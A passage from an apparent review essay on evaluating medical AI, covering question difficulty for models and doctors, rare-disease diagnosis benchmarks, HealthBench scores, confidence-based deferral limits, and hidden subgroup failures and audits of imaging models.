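The prediction assumes that a single ability determines how well a system does on every question. If so, a system that does better than another on common cases must also do better on every rare disease. But a rare disease may require separate knowledge, which a system can lack however well it scores on heart attacks and pneumonia. Among the image models of Liang and colleagues, those that did better on majority cases did worse on minority ones, which also contradicts the assumption.

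Testers may not notice that a system does poorly on rare cases. If 990 of 1,000 test cases are common, they almost entirely determine the estimate of ability, and unexpected failures on the ten rare cases look like bad luck. More complex statistical models can estimate a separate ability for each kind of question, but this requires many rare cases and many test-takers.

It is less clear how far today's large models violate the assumption that one general ability describes their performance. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, from 2025, sorted the errors that seven models made on difficult gastrointestinal cases. Missing knowledge accounted for 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but only 4% of those made by the stronger GPT-4o and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The stronger models' errors came mostly from ignoring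 or misreading clues. If newer models seldom lack the facts about a disease, one general ability might describe them better.

But a system can contain information about a rare disease and still not diagnose it. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recurrent error in which a model identifies clues specific to a rare disease but still selects a common one. Favouring common diseases helps on common cases, so accuracy on those cases would not reveal the error.

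### Are the same questions difficult for people and models?

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to six sets of questions on subjects such as school science, mathematics and logical puzzles. None of the sets was a clinical test. They estimated the questions' difficulty from existing results for more than 4,000 language models on each set, then compared these estimates with common measures of difficulty, such as school grade, length and number of reasoning steps.

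Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in one set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in another mathematics set but −0.08 in the first. In a set of questions on academic and professional subjects, questions with longer answers tended to be easier (−0.28). The difficulty estimates seem to be valid, because newer models not used in the estimates also did steadily worse on the questions rated harder.

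Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and humans find different things difficult, but most of their human measures don't record whether people fail. A question meant for older pupils may be easy for those pupils, and a long calculation may be tedious but simple. The results support a narrower conclusion, that these proxies are poor guides to what models get wrong. Comparing what people and models find difficult requires people's actual answers.

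Medical exams supply them. Xiong and colleagues used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the physician assistants' exam, all with difficulties calculated from real examinees' answers. They compared these difficulties with several other measures:

| Measure | Correlation, medical licensing exam | Correlation, physician assistants' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Length and other surface features | 0.23 | 0.10 |
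| Whether a language model answered correctly | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Probability the model gave the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5's rating of difficulty | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The middle two rows show the best of 13 models with downloadable weights, and the figures ignore whether a correlation is positive or negative. A model's errors only weakly predicted which questions examinees got wrong. This is partly a limit of the method, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly makes too few errors to show much of a pattern. On the physician assistants' exam, the best predictor was a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

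Claude Opus 5's ratings did better, but this need not conflict with the poor ratings from GPT-5.4. The correlations measure only whether a model puts the questions in roughly the right order, and a model can do that fairly well while still rating all of them as too easy.

Two smaller comparisons involve older versions of ChatGPT. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Plus in Ophthalmology*, the model tended to answer correctly the questions that most test-takers got right. In *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine*, ChatGPT outscored physicians at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew on harder questions. These results are compatible because a model's accuracy can drop on the same questions as people's, but by less.

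### Training on easy questions

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn to answer hard questions by training on easy ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones. They also found that reward models, which score other models' answers, could score answers to hard problems after training on easy ones.

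Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six sets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest for models. They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the others and compared its results with those from before the extra training. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For example, a model trained on the easiest bin of academic and professional questions improved on nearby bins, but the gain had mostly disappeared by the middle of the range. Training on one end of the range sometimes made a model worse at the other end.

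The results of Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared it with no extra training. If neither kind of training helps much, both results can be true. Kordi and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies, which mostly relied on human judgements of difficulty and used only two or three levels, labelled many questions "hard" that were easy for models.

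The models they trained had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results don't establish a limit on what the largest models can learn. A tenth of their smallest set is only about 76 questions, so some of the weak gains may reflect a shortage of training data.

This dispute is about what to put in the training data. It is easily confused with the question a hospital faces in clinical validation, which is what a finished system's score on easy cases implies about difficult ones. Suppose one model trains on easy cases and another on difficult ones, and both then get 60% of difficult cases right. Training on easy cases has worked as well as training on difficult ones. But if the first model gets 95% of easy cases right, a hospital that expected the same accuracy on difficult cases would overestimate it by 35 percentage points.

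### Do doctors and AI miss the same cases?

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list of diagnoses 49% of the time, and the models did so 34% to 54% of the time, depending on the model.

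When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician still found it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with the usual 51%. The cases the models missed were therefore harder than average for physicians too. The most accurate model missed 34 cases in every 100. If its errors were unrelated to physicians' errors, it and a physician would both miss about 17 cases in 100. The 30% to 38% range implies that they both missed between 21 and 24.

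A group of five physicians found 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model missed. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong, so a second language model was a less independent check than a doctor. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses. The editors who chose the cases may have left out very common cases and very rare or difficult ones, so the overlap between what models and physicians miss could be different in a clinic.

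Findings in imaging are similar. *A Systematic Review: The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that AI and radiologists both struggle with faint, hazy lung nodules and with nodules hidden behind the heart or diaphragm. The difficulty in these cases seems to come from the image itself, and neither AI nor radiologists can be relied on to correct the other.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI and doctors missed different cancers. In 157 readings, AI found a cancer that a consultant missed, and in 66, the consultant found one that AI missed. For junior doctors, the figures were 502 and 97. Several doctors read the same images, so these are counts of readings, not patients.

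*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. Selecting instances where most radiologists disagree with the AI favours the radiologists, and it excludes any fracture that everyone missed. But the results show that AI can fail on cases that most radiologists get right. Testing only on cases that divide radiologists would miss many of these failures.

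Which cases are difficult for humans can also depend on the hospital. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) covers breast cancers that human readers missed and AI caught, or the reverse. Of the 11 that humans missed, 10 came from a single centre out of six, and the researchers could not explain why. With so few cases this could be chance, but it could also reflect who read the images there.

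### "Hard" benchmarks

Developers often build a hard test by keeping the questions that current models fail. The best-known medical example is HealthBench Hard, a subset of the HealthBench test that OpenAI released in 2025. The full test contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI says it selected the conversations partly for difficulty, so even the full set leans towards difficult cases. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench Hard as 1,000 examples that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time.

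The first two rows of this table come from figures that OpenAI published in 2025, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The maximum is 100, and the scores are not adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | – |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 57.2 |
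| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 31.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 68.2 |

GPT-4o scored 0 on HealthBench Hard and o3 scored 31.6, so the benchmark was much harder for one model than for the other, even though both were in use at the same time. Scores have barely changed since then. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored only 2.6 points more than o3, and small changes in grading between the two publications could account for some of that difference.

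OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the leading models, where the remaining lost marks reflect flaws or disagreements in the grading more than worse answers. Models may therefore still be improving on difficult medical questions. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, and says that gains on that test have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better.

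Selecting questions because models fail them makes this problem worse. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 5,000 questions have a faulty answer key. Good models fail nearly all of those 100 because their correct answers don't match the key. If developers keep the 1,000 questions that models fail most often, the faulty ones grow from 2% of the full set to 10% of the hard one. A later model that solves 800 of the 900 sound questions still fails 200, half of them because of errors in the key.

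Reply length also affects scores, because longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. To adjust for this, OpenAI deducts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard for every 500 characters above 2,000. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6, 3.5 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. An extra 500 characters, or about 80 words, could therefore raise an unadjusted score by as much as the difference between the two models.

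HealthBench Professional consists of questions that clinicians put to a model in their work. OpenAI chose its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that when the test came out in April 2026, replies written by physicians scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 64.7 after adjustment for length. By the test's scoring criteria, the questions are harder for physicians than for current models, though OpenAI made both the test and the models. The questions may not stay hard for models for long, since the unadjusted score rose by 11 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

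A test made of cases that models fail also leaves out dangerous cases that they normally get right. If models recognise nearly every heart attack, the test will contain almost none, so it could not show whether a new version had become slightly worse at recognising them. Missing one more heart attack in every hundred would mean thousands more missed each year in the United States.

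## Language model tests on rare and common diseases

Tests built from patients' records can measure the effect of rarity more directly than exam questions, because epidemiologists have estimated how many people have each disease. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, used the Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 patient records from published reports. Each record lists a patient's findings in standard terms, such as "seizures" or "short stature", and gives the confirmed diagnosis. The researchers sampled 2,000 records, gave the findings to a range of language models and asked each model to rank the five most likely diseases.

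Jiang and colleagues grouped the patients using prevalence figures from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than 10 people in a million, and "less rare" ones affect at least that many. Even the less rare diseases meet the usual definition of rare, fewer than one person in 2,000, so the test compares rare diseases with rarer ones and includes no common diseases. The researchers separately analysed the diseases with no documented prevalence in Orphanet, which were more than half of the 780 in the collection.

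The table shows how often some of the systems put the correct diagnosis first:

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small) | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (small) | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (specialised in medicine) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Matching program without a language model | 31.4% | 25.6% |

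Jiang and colleagues tested eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Seven scored between 33% and 41% on less rare diseases, and none scored above 4.6% on ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, did several times better. Reasoning before answering added 1.9 points to its score on the patients for whom it returned answers both with and without reasoning. The gain seems to be almost four points when all answers are counted, but with reasoning on, the model returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the missing patients were harder to diagnose. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

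A few well-known diseases account for much of the drop. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic condition that causes tumours along the nerves, makes up 405 of the collection's 1,167 less rare patients, so a model that recognised only this disease would still score 35% on that group. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases hardly changed. The drop between the two groups was then twofold to sixfold, compared with roughly ninefold to 25-fold when each patient counted equally.

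Rarity may also matter less than how much doctors have written about a disease. Jiang and colleagues note that an analysis of another test, RareArena, found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, and attributed differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention each disease. They tried to separate the two explanations by pairing less rare and ultra-rare diseases that had similar numbers of records in the collection. The accuracy gap remained, but they could form only 13 pairs. If accuracy depends on how much has been written about a disease, a hospital can't predict which diseases its model will miss from how often the hospital sees them.

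Some of the ultra-rare patients could be diagnosed from a list of findings. The matching program, which Jiang and colleagues wrote, compares the list with a profile of each known disease and gives more weight to unusual findings. Its score of 25.6% is uncertain because the profile and the patient's record often come from the same paper. The program scored 49.4% before any correction. Removing findings that only the patient's own paper supported lowered the score to 25.6%, and removing every finding that paper supported lowered it to 5.2%, about the level of the best small models. The program scored 23.0% on patients from three outside collections.

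### Answering only the confident cases

If a model is often wrong, a hospital might let it answer only when it is confident and pass the other patients to a clinician. Jiang and colleagues use a simple limit to check whether this can work.

Suppose a model's first answer is right for a share *p* of *N* patients, and the hospital uses its answer for a share *c* of them. There are only *pN* right answers to choose from, and the model answers *cN* patients. The number of right answers among those it gives can't exceed either figure. Dividing by *cN* gives

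accuracy on answered patients ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

Llama-3.1-8B was right about 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 46 in every 1,000. If a hospital used only the 100 answers with the highest confidence scores out of every 1,000, at most 46 would be right and at least 54 would be wrong. The other 900 patients would get no answer from the model. A better confidence score can't raise this limit, because it only changes which answers the hospital uses. For at least half of the answers used to be right, the hospital could use the model's answers for no more than 9.2% of these patients.

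The limit applies to each subgroup separately. If a model gives the right answer for 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases and answers confidently for half of them, more than 90% of those confident answers must be wrong, however well it does on other patients.

A model may not reach the limit. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right about 4.3% of ultra-rare patients, and its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time. Yet among the 16% of answers it was most confident in, only 16% were right, compared with a limit of 27%. Llama's confidence was much less useful because it gave nearly all its answers the same rating.

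DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning was right about more than 10% of the patients, so with a perfect confidence score its accuracy would be 100% at 10% coverage, but only 74% at 25% coverage. With its actual confidence score, about 76% of its most confident tenth of answers were right, with ties between equally confident answers broken in the model's favour. Deferral can therefore be useful with a stronger model.

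A hospital can also ask for a short list of diagnoses, though someone then has to work through the list. Llama had the right disease among its top five for 8.4% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, which raises the highest accuracy it could reach at 10% coverage from 46% to 84%. When five diagnoses are allowed, this limit no longer rules out being right half the time for four of the eight small models.

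Passing a patient to a clinician also carries risk. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Choosing which patients the model answers for can be unfair too. When Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between their matching program's top two scores, the program flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings as confident cases, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Patients at a first appointment tend to have few recorded findings, so they would seldom benefit.

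Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying such a system as 80% accurate on the tenth of cases where it is most confident would require about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. It would require more if the system tends to make the same errors on patients with the same disease.

### Why tests of rare diseases disagree

Reported accuracy in other tests ranges from below 20% to above 70%. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), which introduces a model called RareSeek-R1, describes the results of earlier attempts as mixed and often contradictory.

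In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) took 5,213 cases from an earlier version of the Phenopacket Store and turned each case's list of findings into a short text. They compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program genetics laboratories widely use to match patients to known diseases. Exomiser normally also reads the patient's genetic data, but here it received only the findings.

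In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used hospital notes instead of published cases. They used software to search the records of 1,000 patients from a Boston hospital for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. This left 145 patients with an average of 128 findings each. Five language models that anyone can download then had to name the ten most likely rare diseases for each patient.

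Zhao, Wu and colleagues built DeepRare, a system based on a language model (*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, 2025). It searches the web, medical databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, proposes diagnoses, and then looks for further evidence for or against them. If it rejects them all, it searches again. *Nature* published the work under the same title in February 2026.

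| Test | Cases | Best language model system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 5,213 from published reports | o1-preview, 23.6% | Exomiser, 35.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ultra-rare only | 939 from published reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 22.4% | Matching program, 25.6% |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | 145 hospital patients with 192 rare diseases | Llama 3.3 70B, 20.3% | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven public datasets, averaged | DeepRare, 57.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 33.4% |

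Each percentage is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was listed first, but the rows are not a ranking because the studies scored answers differently. For example, Reese and colleagues accepted the name of a disease family when the correct answer was one of its subtypes, while Jiang and colleagues required the exact entry in a disease catalogue.

Test collections also differ in their mix of diseases and in how many patients they include for each disease. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies and found an average accuracy of 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store and 52.0% on RareBench, another popular collection. Ultra-rare diseases make up 52.8% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store and 29.3% of those in RareBench. But a third collection, MAC Medline, has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases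 as RareBench, and models without extra tools scored 16% to 20% on it, compared with 32% to 46% on RareBench. MAC Medline has one patient for each disease, while part of RareBench has many, so a model can get many RareBench cases right by recognising a few diseases.

Access to outside information makes a large difference to accuracy. GPT-4o alone was right 26.1% of the time on five public datasets, and 54.7% when it ran inside DeepRare. Some of the gain may depend on DeepRare's case bank, which includes earlier patients from two of the hospitals that supplied test cases. A hospital without such an archive might see a smaller improvement.

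Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from the case bank, but the search tools could still find the answer on the web, in the paper that first described a test patient. A language model without search may have been trained on that paper. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 sets of results in their review at high risk of bias, 18 of them partly because test cases might have leaked into the training data. Programs such as Exomiser have a related problem, since their disease profiles can come from the same papers as the test patients. Leakage could therefore raise the scores on both sides of Reese and colleagues' comparison, by an unknown amount on each.

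Training on a disease helped MINT, a specialised model in the review, far more with that disease than with others. MINT was right about 47.6% of external patients whose diseases appeared in its training data, and 7.0% of those whose diseases did not. A model without this training that could look things up was right about 13.8% of the second group. Comparing MINT's results on the two groups tests whether accuracy carries over between diseases more directly than any overall score does, and MINT's accuracy mostly did not carry over.

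The format of the case also affects accuracy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones. On full patient notes from three Chinese hospitals, its top five diagnoses included the right disease in 67%, 73% and 84% of cases. When the researchers reduced the same notes to lists of standard findings, these figures fell to 35%, 29% and 56%. A list leaves out the order of events and much of the detail. RaDaR learned mainly from full text, so lists may be especially difficult for it. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats, but they compared results across studies that tested different systems on different patients.

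This complicates DeepRare's comparison with doctors. Five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases diagnosed 163 patients and put the right disease first 54.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DeepRare. Both received only a list of findings, though the physicians could search for information. If having only a list lowers doctors' accuracy as much as it lowers RaDaR's, they would do better with the patient's actual notes. The researchers had also dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the physicians considered the information insufficient.

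Developers' interests probably also affect these results. Reese's co-authors include people who developed Exomiser, and Exomiser did best in their study. Jiang and colleagues' matching program led on ultra-rare diseases in their test, Zhao and colleagues' DeepRare beat Exomiser in theirs, and Chen and colleagues' RaDaR beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 points in theirs. This doesn't require dishonesty, since developers know how to set up their own system and tend to test it on the kind of data they designed it for.

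Zhao and colleagues also asked specialists to examine 200 cases in which DeepRare had missed the diagnosis. Only 2.5% of the failures came from wrong facts. In 41%, DeepRare gave too much weight to vague findings or too little to informative ones, and in 38.5% it picked a disease that closely resembles the right one. This agrees with the earlier finding that stronger models rarely fail for lack of knowledge, although DeepRare can look facts up.

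### Does the software help doctors?

Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether doctors make better diagnoses when they use RaDaR, because benchmarks of software alone can't show this. They assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR, and 76 completed the trial. Each diagnosed five cases from their own field (neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics).

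Without help, the two groups of doctors were right about 12% and 13% of the time. The first group was right 28.0% of the time with internet search. The second was right 49.4% of the time with both internet search and RaDaR, a difference of 21.4 points (95% interval, 11.2 to 31.7), and took about the same time per case. This is good evidence that RaDaR helped doctors with these cases. However, the other group had only internet search, so the result does not show whether RaDaR is better than a general language model that doctors can already use.

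The doctors using RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. Combined with the accuracy figures, this works out at about 60 confident errors in 180 cases with RaDaR (33%) and 39 in 200 without it (about 20%), even though the doctors using RaDaR made fewer errors overall. A doctor who is unsure may order another test or ask a colleague, so confident errors could be more dangerous. The trial used written cases and did not follow patients, and Chen and colleagues describe the confidence analysis as exploratory.

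### Common and rare diseases in the same test

Hardly any of this evidence compares rare diseases with common ones. An early exception is *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2* (Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 110 cases from many fields of medicine. It scored the models on diagnosis, suggested examinations and treatment, and also tested a simple Google search on diagnosis. GPT-4 did best overall. Both models and Google did better on frequent diseases than on rare ones, but the models' treatment advice was no better for frequent diseases.

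Google's results followed the same pattern, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to language models. Less information may be available about rare diseases, or their symptoms may suggest common diseases first. The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

The RareLens trial, described earlier, also included both kinds of patient, and its first step was to decide whether to raise an alert for a rare disease. Most of the newer tests skip that step. Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked specifically for rare diseases, and Zhao and colleagues say that DeepRare is mainly for patients who already know they may have one. In a general clinic, somebody first has to suspect that an apparently ordinary complaint has an unusual cause. A model could be excellent at choosing among 5,000 rare diseases and still miss a spinal abscess because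 the question gives no reason to look beyond back pain.

A fair comparison would give one model common and rare cases in the same format, with the same amount of information and the same scoring, and without hinting at which cases are rare. It would also have to report results for each disease, because a few well-known diseases could otherwise dominate the rare group, as neurofibromatosis dominated the less rare group in Jiang and colleagues' study.

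### From difficult published cases to everyday patients

A system that solves cases most doctors get wrong may also seem likely to handle ordinary ones. The best-known example is King and Nori's system, which scored 85.5% on difficult journal cases. In their benchmark, the system gets a brief description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Under the Rasch model, a system that gets 85.5% of cases right at difficulty 3 would get about 99% right at difficulty 0.

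Everyday cases involve familiar diseases, but their records are often worse, so they are not simply the easier versions of the same task that the prediction assumes. Journals publish cases that were eventually solved, and the reports include the clues that mattered. Zhao and colleagues class published cases as relatively easy for this reason, even though the diseases are rare. DeepRare put the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases from one small set of papers, but in only 29% of cases from the Boston hospital's discharge notes. The figure was higher at a Shanghai hospital, at 58%, possibly because doctors were already examining many of those patients for genetic disease.

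RaDaR's results do not show the same fall. Its top five included the right disease for 42.5% of published cases that stopped before any decisive test, and for 70.3% of cases that continued up to the diagnosis. Its results on full notes from four hospitals ranged from 48% to 84%. Accuracy may therefore depend more on how much of the investigation the record includes than on whether the case comes from a journal or a hospital, and at a patient's first visit most of the investigation has yet to happen.

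The second problem is that nearly every patient in a collection of puzzles has something unusual, so a system loses little by preferring unusual diagnoses. In a general clinic, where few patients have a rare disease, the same preference could produce far more false alarms than correct suspicions. Good performance on puzzles shows that the system can combine many clues and recognise diseases that doctors miss, but it doesn't show that the system can tell when a headache has an ordinary cause.

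Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR in conditions closer to everyday practice, using 113 patients who had seen doctors several times before anyone suspected the right disease. They gave it the notes from each visit in turn and let it list up to ten diseases. In 61% of patients, the final diagnosis appeared on the list before a doctor at the hospital had written it down, and the average lead across all patients was 1.9 months. But because the researchers selected only patients who turned out to have a rare disease, the study couldn't measure how many patients without one would have had needless tests if doctors had followed up every list.

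## Subgroup studies and audits of medical imaging AI

Rare diseases have names, so testers can sort patients by diagnosis. In medical imaging, a single label such as "fracture" often covers cases that look different and carry different risks. If a model does badly on one of these unlabelled groups (hidden stratification), testers have to find the group before they can measure the problem. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tried three ways of finding such groups on models that read X-rays.

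### Finding a hidden subgroup

The most direct way to test a model on different subtypes is for an expert to decide in advance which ones matter and label them in the test set, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures but, judging by the reported rates, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

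Schema completion covers only the subtypes an expert thinks of. In an error audit, the expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist who did this for a chest X-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. Its overall AUC was 0.87, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. But patients who have just arrived with a collapsed lung have no drain yet, and untreated cases are the life-threatening ones.

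Software can do part of the search for subgroups on which a model does poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a clustering program to group images that the model represented in similar ways, then compared the groups' error rates. Only 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a radiologist who looked at both groups could well have spotted the difference. On X-rays of arms and legs, the program did not separate the known subtypes. It was also limited to groups of more than 100 images, so it couldn't have isolated a very rare subtype.

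| Task | Overall result | Weak subgroup | Subgroup's share of abnormal cases | Result on subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 98.1% sensitivity | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90.0% sensitivity |
| Any abnormality in a limb | AUC 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC 0.87 | No chest drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 |

Rarity does not explain these gaps well. The model did badly on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the labelled limb abnormalities, and very well (AUC 0.98) on metal implants, the least common at 11%. Poor labels are a more likely cause, since only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal in the dataset. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this gap clinically unimportant because degenerative disease is rarely urgent, but the smaller gap on collapsed lungs is much more worrying.

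### The hip fracture audit

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) later examined the hip fracture model more fully. It first compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays of emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Half the cases had a fracture, and surgery confirmed most of the fractures. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its chosen threshold, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

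Part of the model's lead came from the scoring. When radiologists answered "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the main analysis counted the fracture as missed. Counting that answer as a success raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985.

The researchers then tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's medical centre in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed 10 of 40 fractures. The AUC didn't reflect this drop because it doesn't change if every score falls together. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%.

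The model performed well in the subgroups chosen in advance, which were men and women, four age groups and nine overlapping kinds of fracture. Its lowest AUC was 0.964, on nine subtle fractures, and this was the only group in which the radiologists did better (0.982). These comparisons could have hidden a real weakness. The 2019 study, which had more fractures and counted the ones the model missed, found significantly lower sensitivity for both subtle and cervical fractures.

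Finally, a radiologist looked at all ten errors and noticed that bones with an abnormal appearance came up unusually often. The researchers went back through the 400 X-rays and found six such cases, with either a badly deformed hip joint or Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. Two of these errors were missed fractures, and the third was its only false alarm.

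Three errors in six cases give an exact 95% interval of about 12% to 88%, and even the lower end is well above 2.5%. If abnormal bones made no difference, at least three of the ten errors would be among a given six X-rays only about once in 5,000 times. But the radiologist singled out this group after seeing the errors and might have noticed some other shared feature instead, so the chance of a coincidence is higher than that.

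Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. This is reasonable if somebody follows up on what the audit finds. Estimating the error rate on hips with abnormal bones to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 such hips. If six in every 400 X-rays show one, testers would have to search more than 6,000 X-rays. An error review also can't reveal weaknesses on cases missing from the test.

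One of the nine missed fractures was badly displaced, which a person would normally see easily. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced the model suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and often ignored the outer edge. The model may have missed this fracture because the broken pieces lined up to look like an intact inner edge, but heat maps are unreliable and this was a single case.

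Another fracture tool made a similar mistake. According to *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, it missed a markedly displaced collarbone fracture that 11 of 15 readers found unaided. When they used the tool, 14 of them found the fracture, so the tool's mistake does not seem to have misled them.

### How an audit works

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a general procedure and used the hip fracture model as an example. They adapted it from a framework that Raji and colleagues had written for AI of all kinds. The audit has five stages:

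1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. Mapping: they trace how data reach the system and what staff do with its output, and list what could go wrong.
3. Collecting materials: they gather the test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself.
4. Testing: they review errors, compare subgroups and try inputs chosen to make the system fail.
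5. Reflection: they decide whether the hospital can go on using the system, and with what precautions.

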